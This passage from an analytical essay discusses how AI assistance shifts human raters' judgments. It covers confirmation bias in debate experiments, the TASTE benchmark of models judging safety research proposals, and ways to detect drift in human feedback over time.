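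Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. But everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have concluded without it. Participants may also have lacked the expertise to recognize a mistake. Their research was of some use, since they moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

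Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better on hard questions than people or the chatbot did alone. On factual questions, people exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, but the pattern also suggests that people answered what they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. People can improve their scores this way without detecting any errors. As models improve, people who follow this strategy will know fewer of the answers themselves and defer more often.

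These experiments tested brief and simple forms of debate and guidance. Longer debates, in which each side can answer the other, might work better.

### Can AI replace the judges?

If it is hard to help people make difficult judgments, a company might prefer to leave those judgments to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model's score is how often it prefers the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close enough to 50 percent that they could have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

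The 77 percent figure depends on how Baig and colleagues built the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four of ten safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, the team compared that researcher's preference with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

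Researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. After discussion, agreement with the most confident researchers was 68 percent, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. Even experts therefore give little reliable guidance on most close calls, and a model trained on their first impressions would be learning partly from noise.

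The models' results are also uncertain. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Changing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. Models also often favored the proposal that best answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web, so both may have judged less well than they could have.

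One model came closer to human judges on a related task. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 agreed with a panel of people 80.5 percent of the time about which of two research proposals was better, close to the 83.1 percent for individual reviewers. But it identified the panel's favorite only 55 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for individual reviewers.

Without an answer key, companies need human judgments to check whether an AI judge is good enough. A test such as *TASTE* can't show that a model has better judgment than the experts, because every disagreement with them counts as an error. If the experts' standards changed, the test would need new labels, and a model that kept to the old standard would score lower.

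### Safeguards against drift

The simplest way to detect drift is to have people rate some of the same items in every round, without telling them which ones, as the Duke study did with one research idea. Jain and colleagues used a related method, testing unaided workers again in each round, which showed that workers had improved with practice and that the assistant had stopped helping.

Repeated items show whether judgments have changed but not whether they have become worse. To check for that, a company can mix in answers it already knows to be right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues needed experts to establish the correct answers beforehand to see that people were becoming surer of wrong ones.

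Such checks need a lot of data. Suppose raters accept 20 percent of the planted wrong answers one year and 25 percent the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, a company would need about 1,100 judgments of planted wrong answers each year, and more if each rater made several. The planted answers would also have to be as polished as those of current models, or raters could pass the test and still miss the errors those models make.

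Checking raters against known answers works in some of the roles Coyne describes, such as when raters provide evidence about facts or extend the designers' judgment. But if raters represent the public, marking them against the company's answers defeats the purpose, and Coyne advises against it. A company could still give these raters the same items again and ask why any of their views had changed.

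Barring raters from using AI while they work protects their ratings from the kind of influence that Schroeder and colleagues measured. But the rule is hard to enforce online, and it can't undo what raters have already learned from chatbots at home. To estimate the effect of that earlier use, they could be compared with raters who seldom use AI, although the two groups may also differ in age, education or attitude.

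Raters who have AI help can record their own verdict before seeing the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. It isn't enough on its own, because Recchia's participants also gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer and still became more confident in its mistakes. But the company still gets first verdicts that the AI's answer didn't influence, and can compare them from year to year.

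Asking people to rate the same items again after a delay, without AI, can help separate a lasting change from a temporary one. In the four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people's accuracy fell much more right after they had used a chatbot than at the start of a session. A company that retested raters only at the end of a shift might mistake tiredness for a change in standards. After several weeks, raters are also less likely to remember their earlier scores and repeat them to seem consistent.
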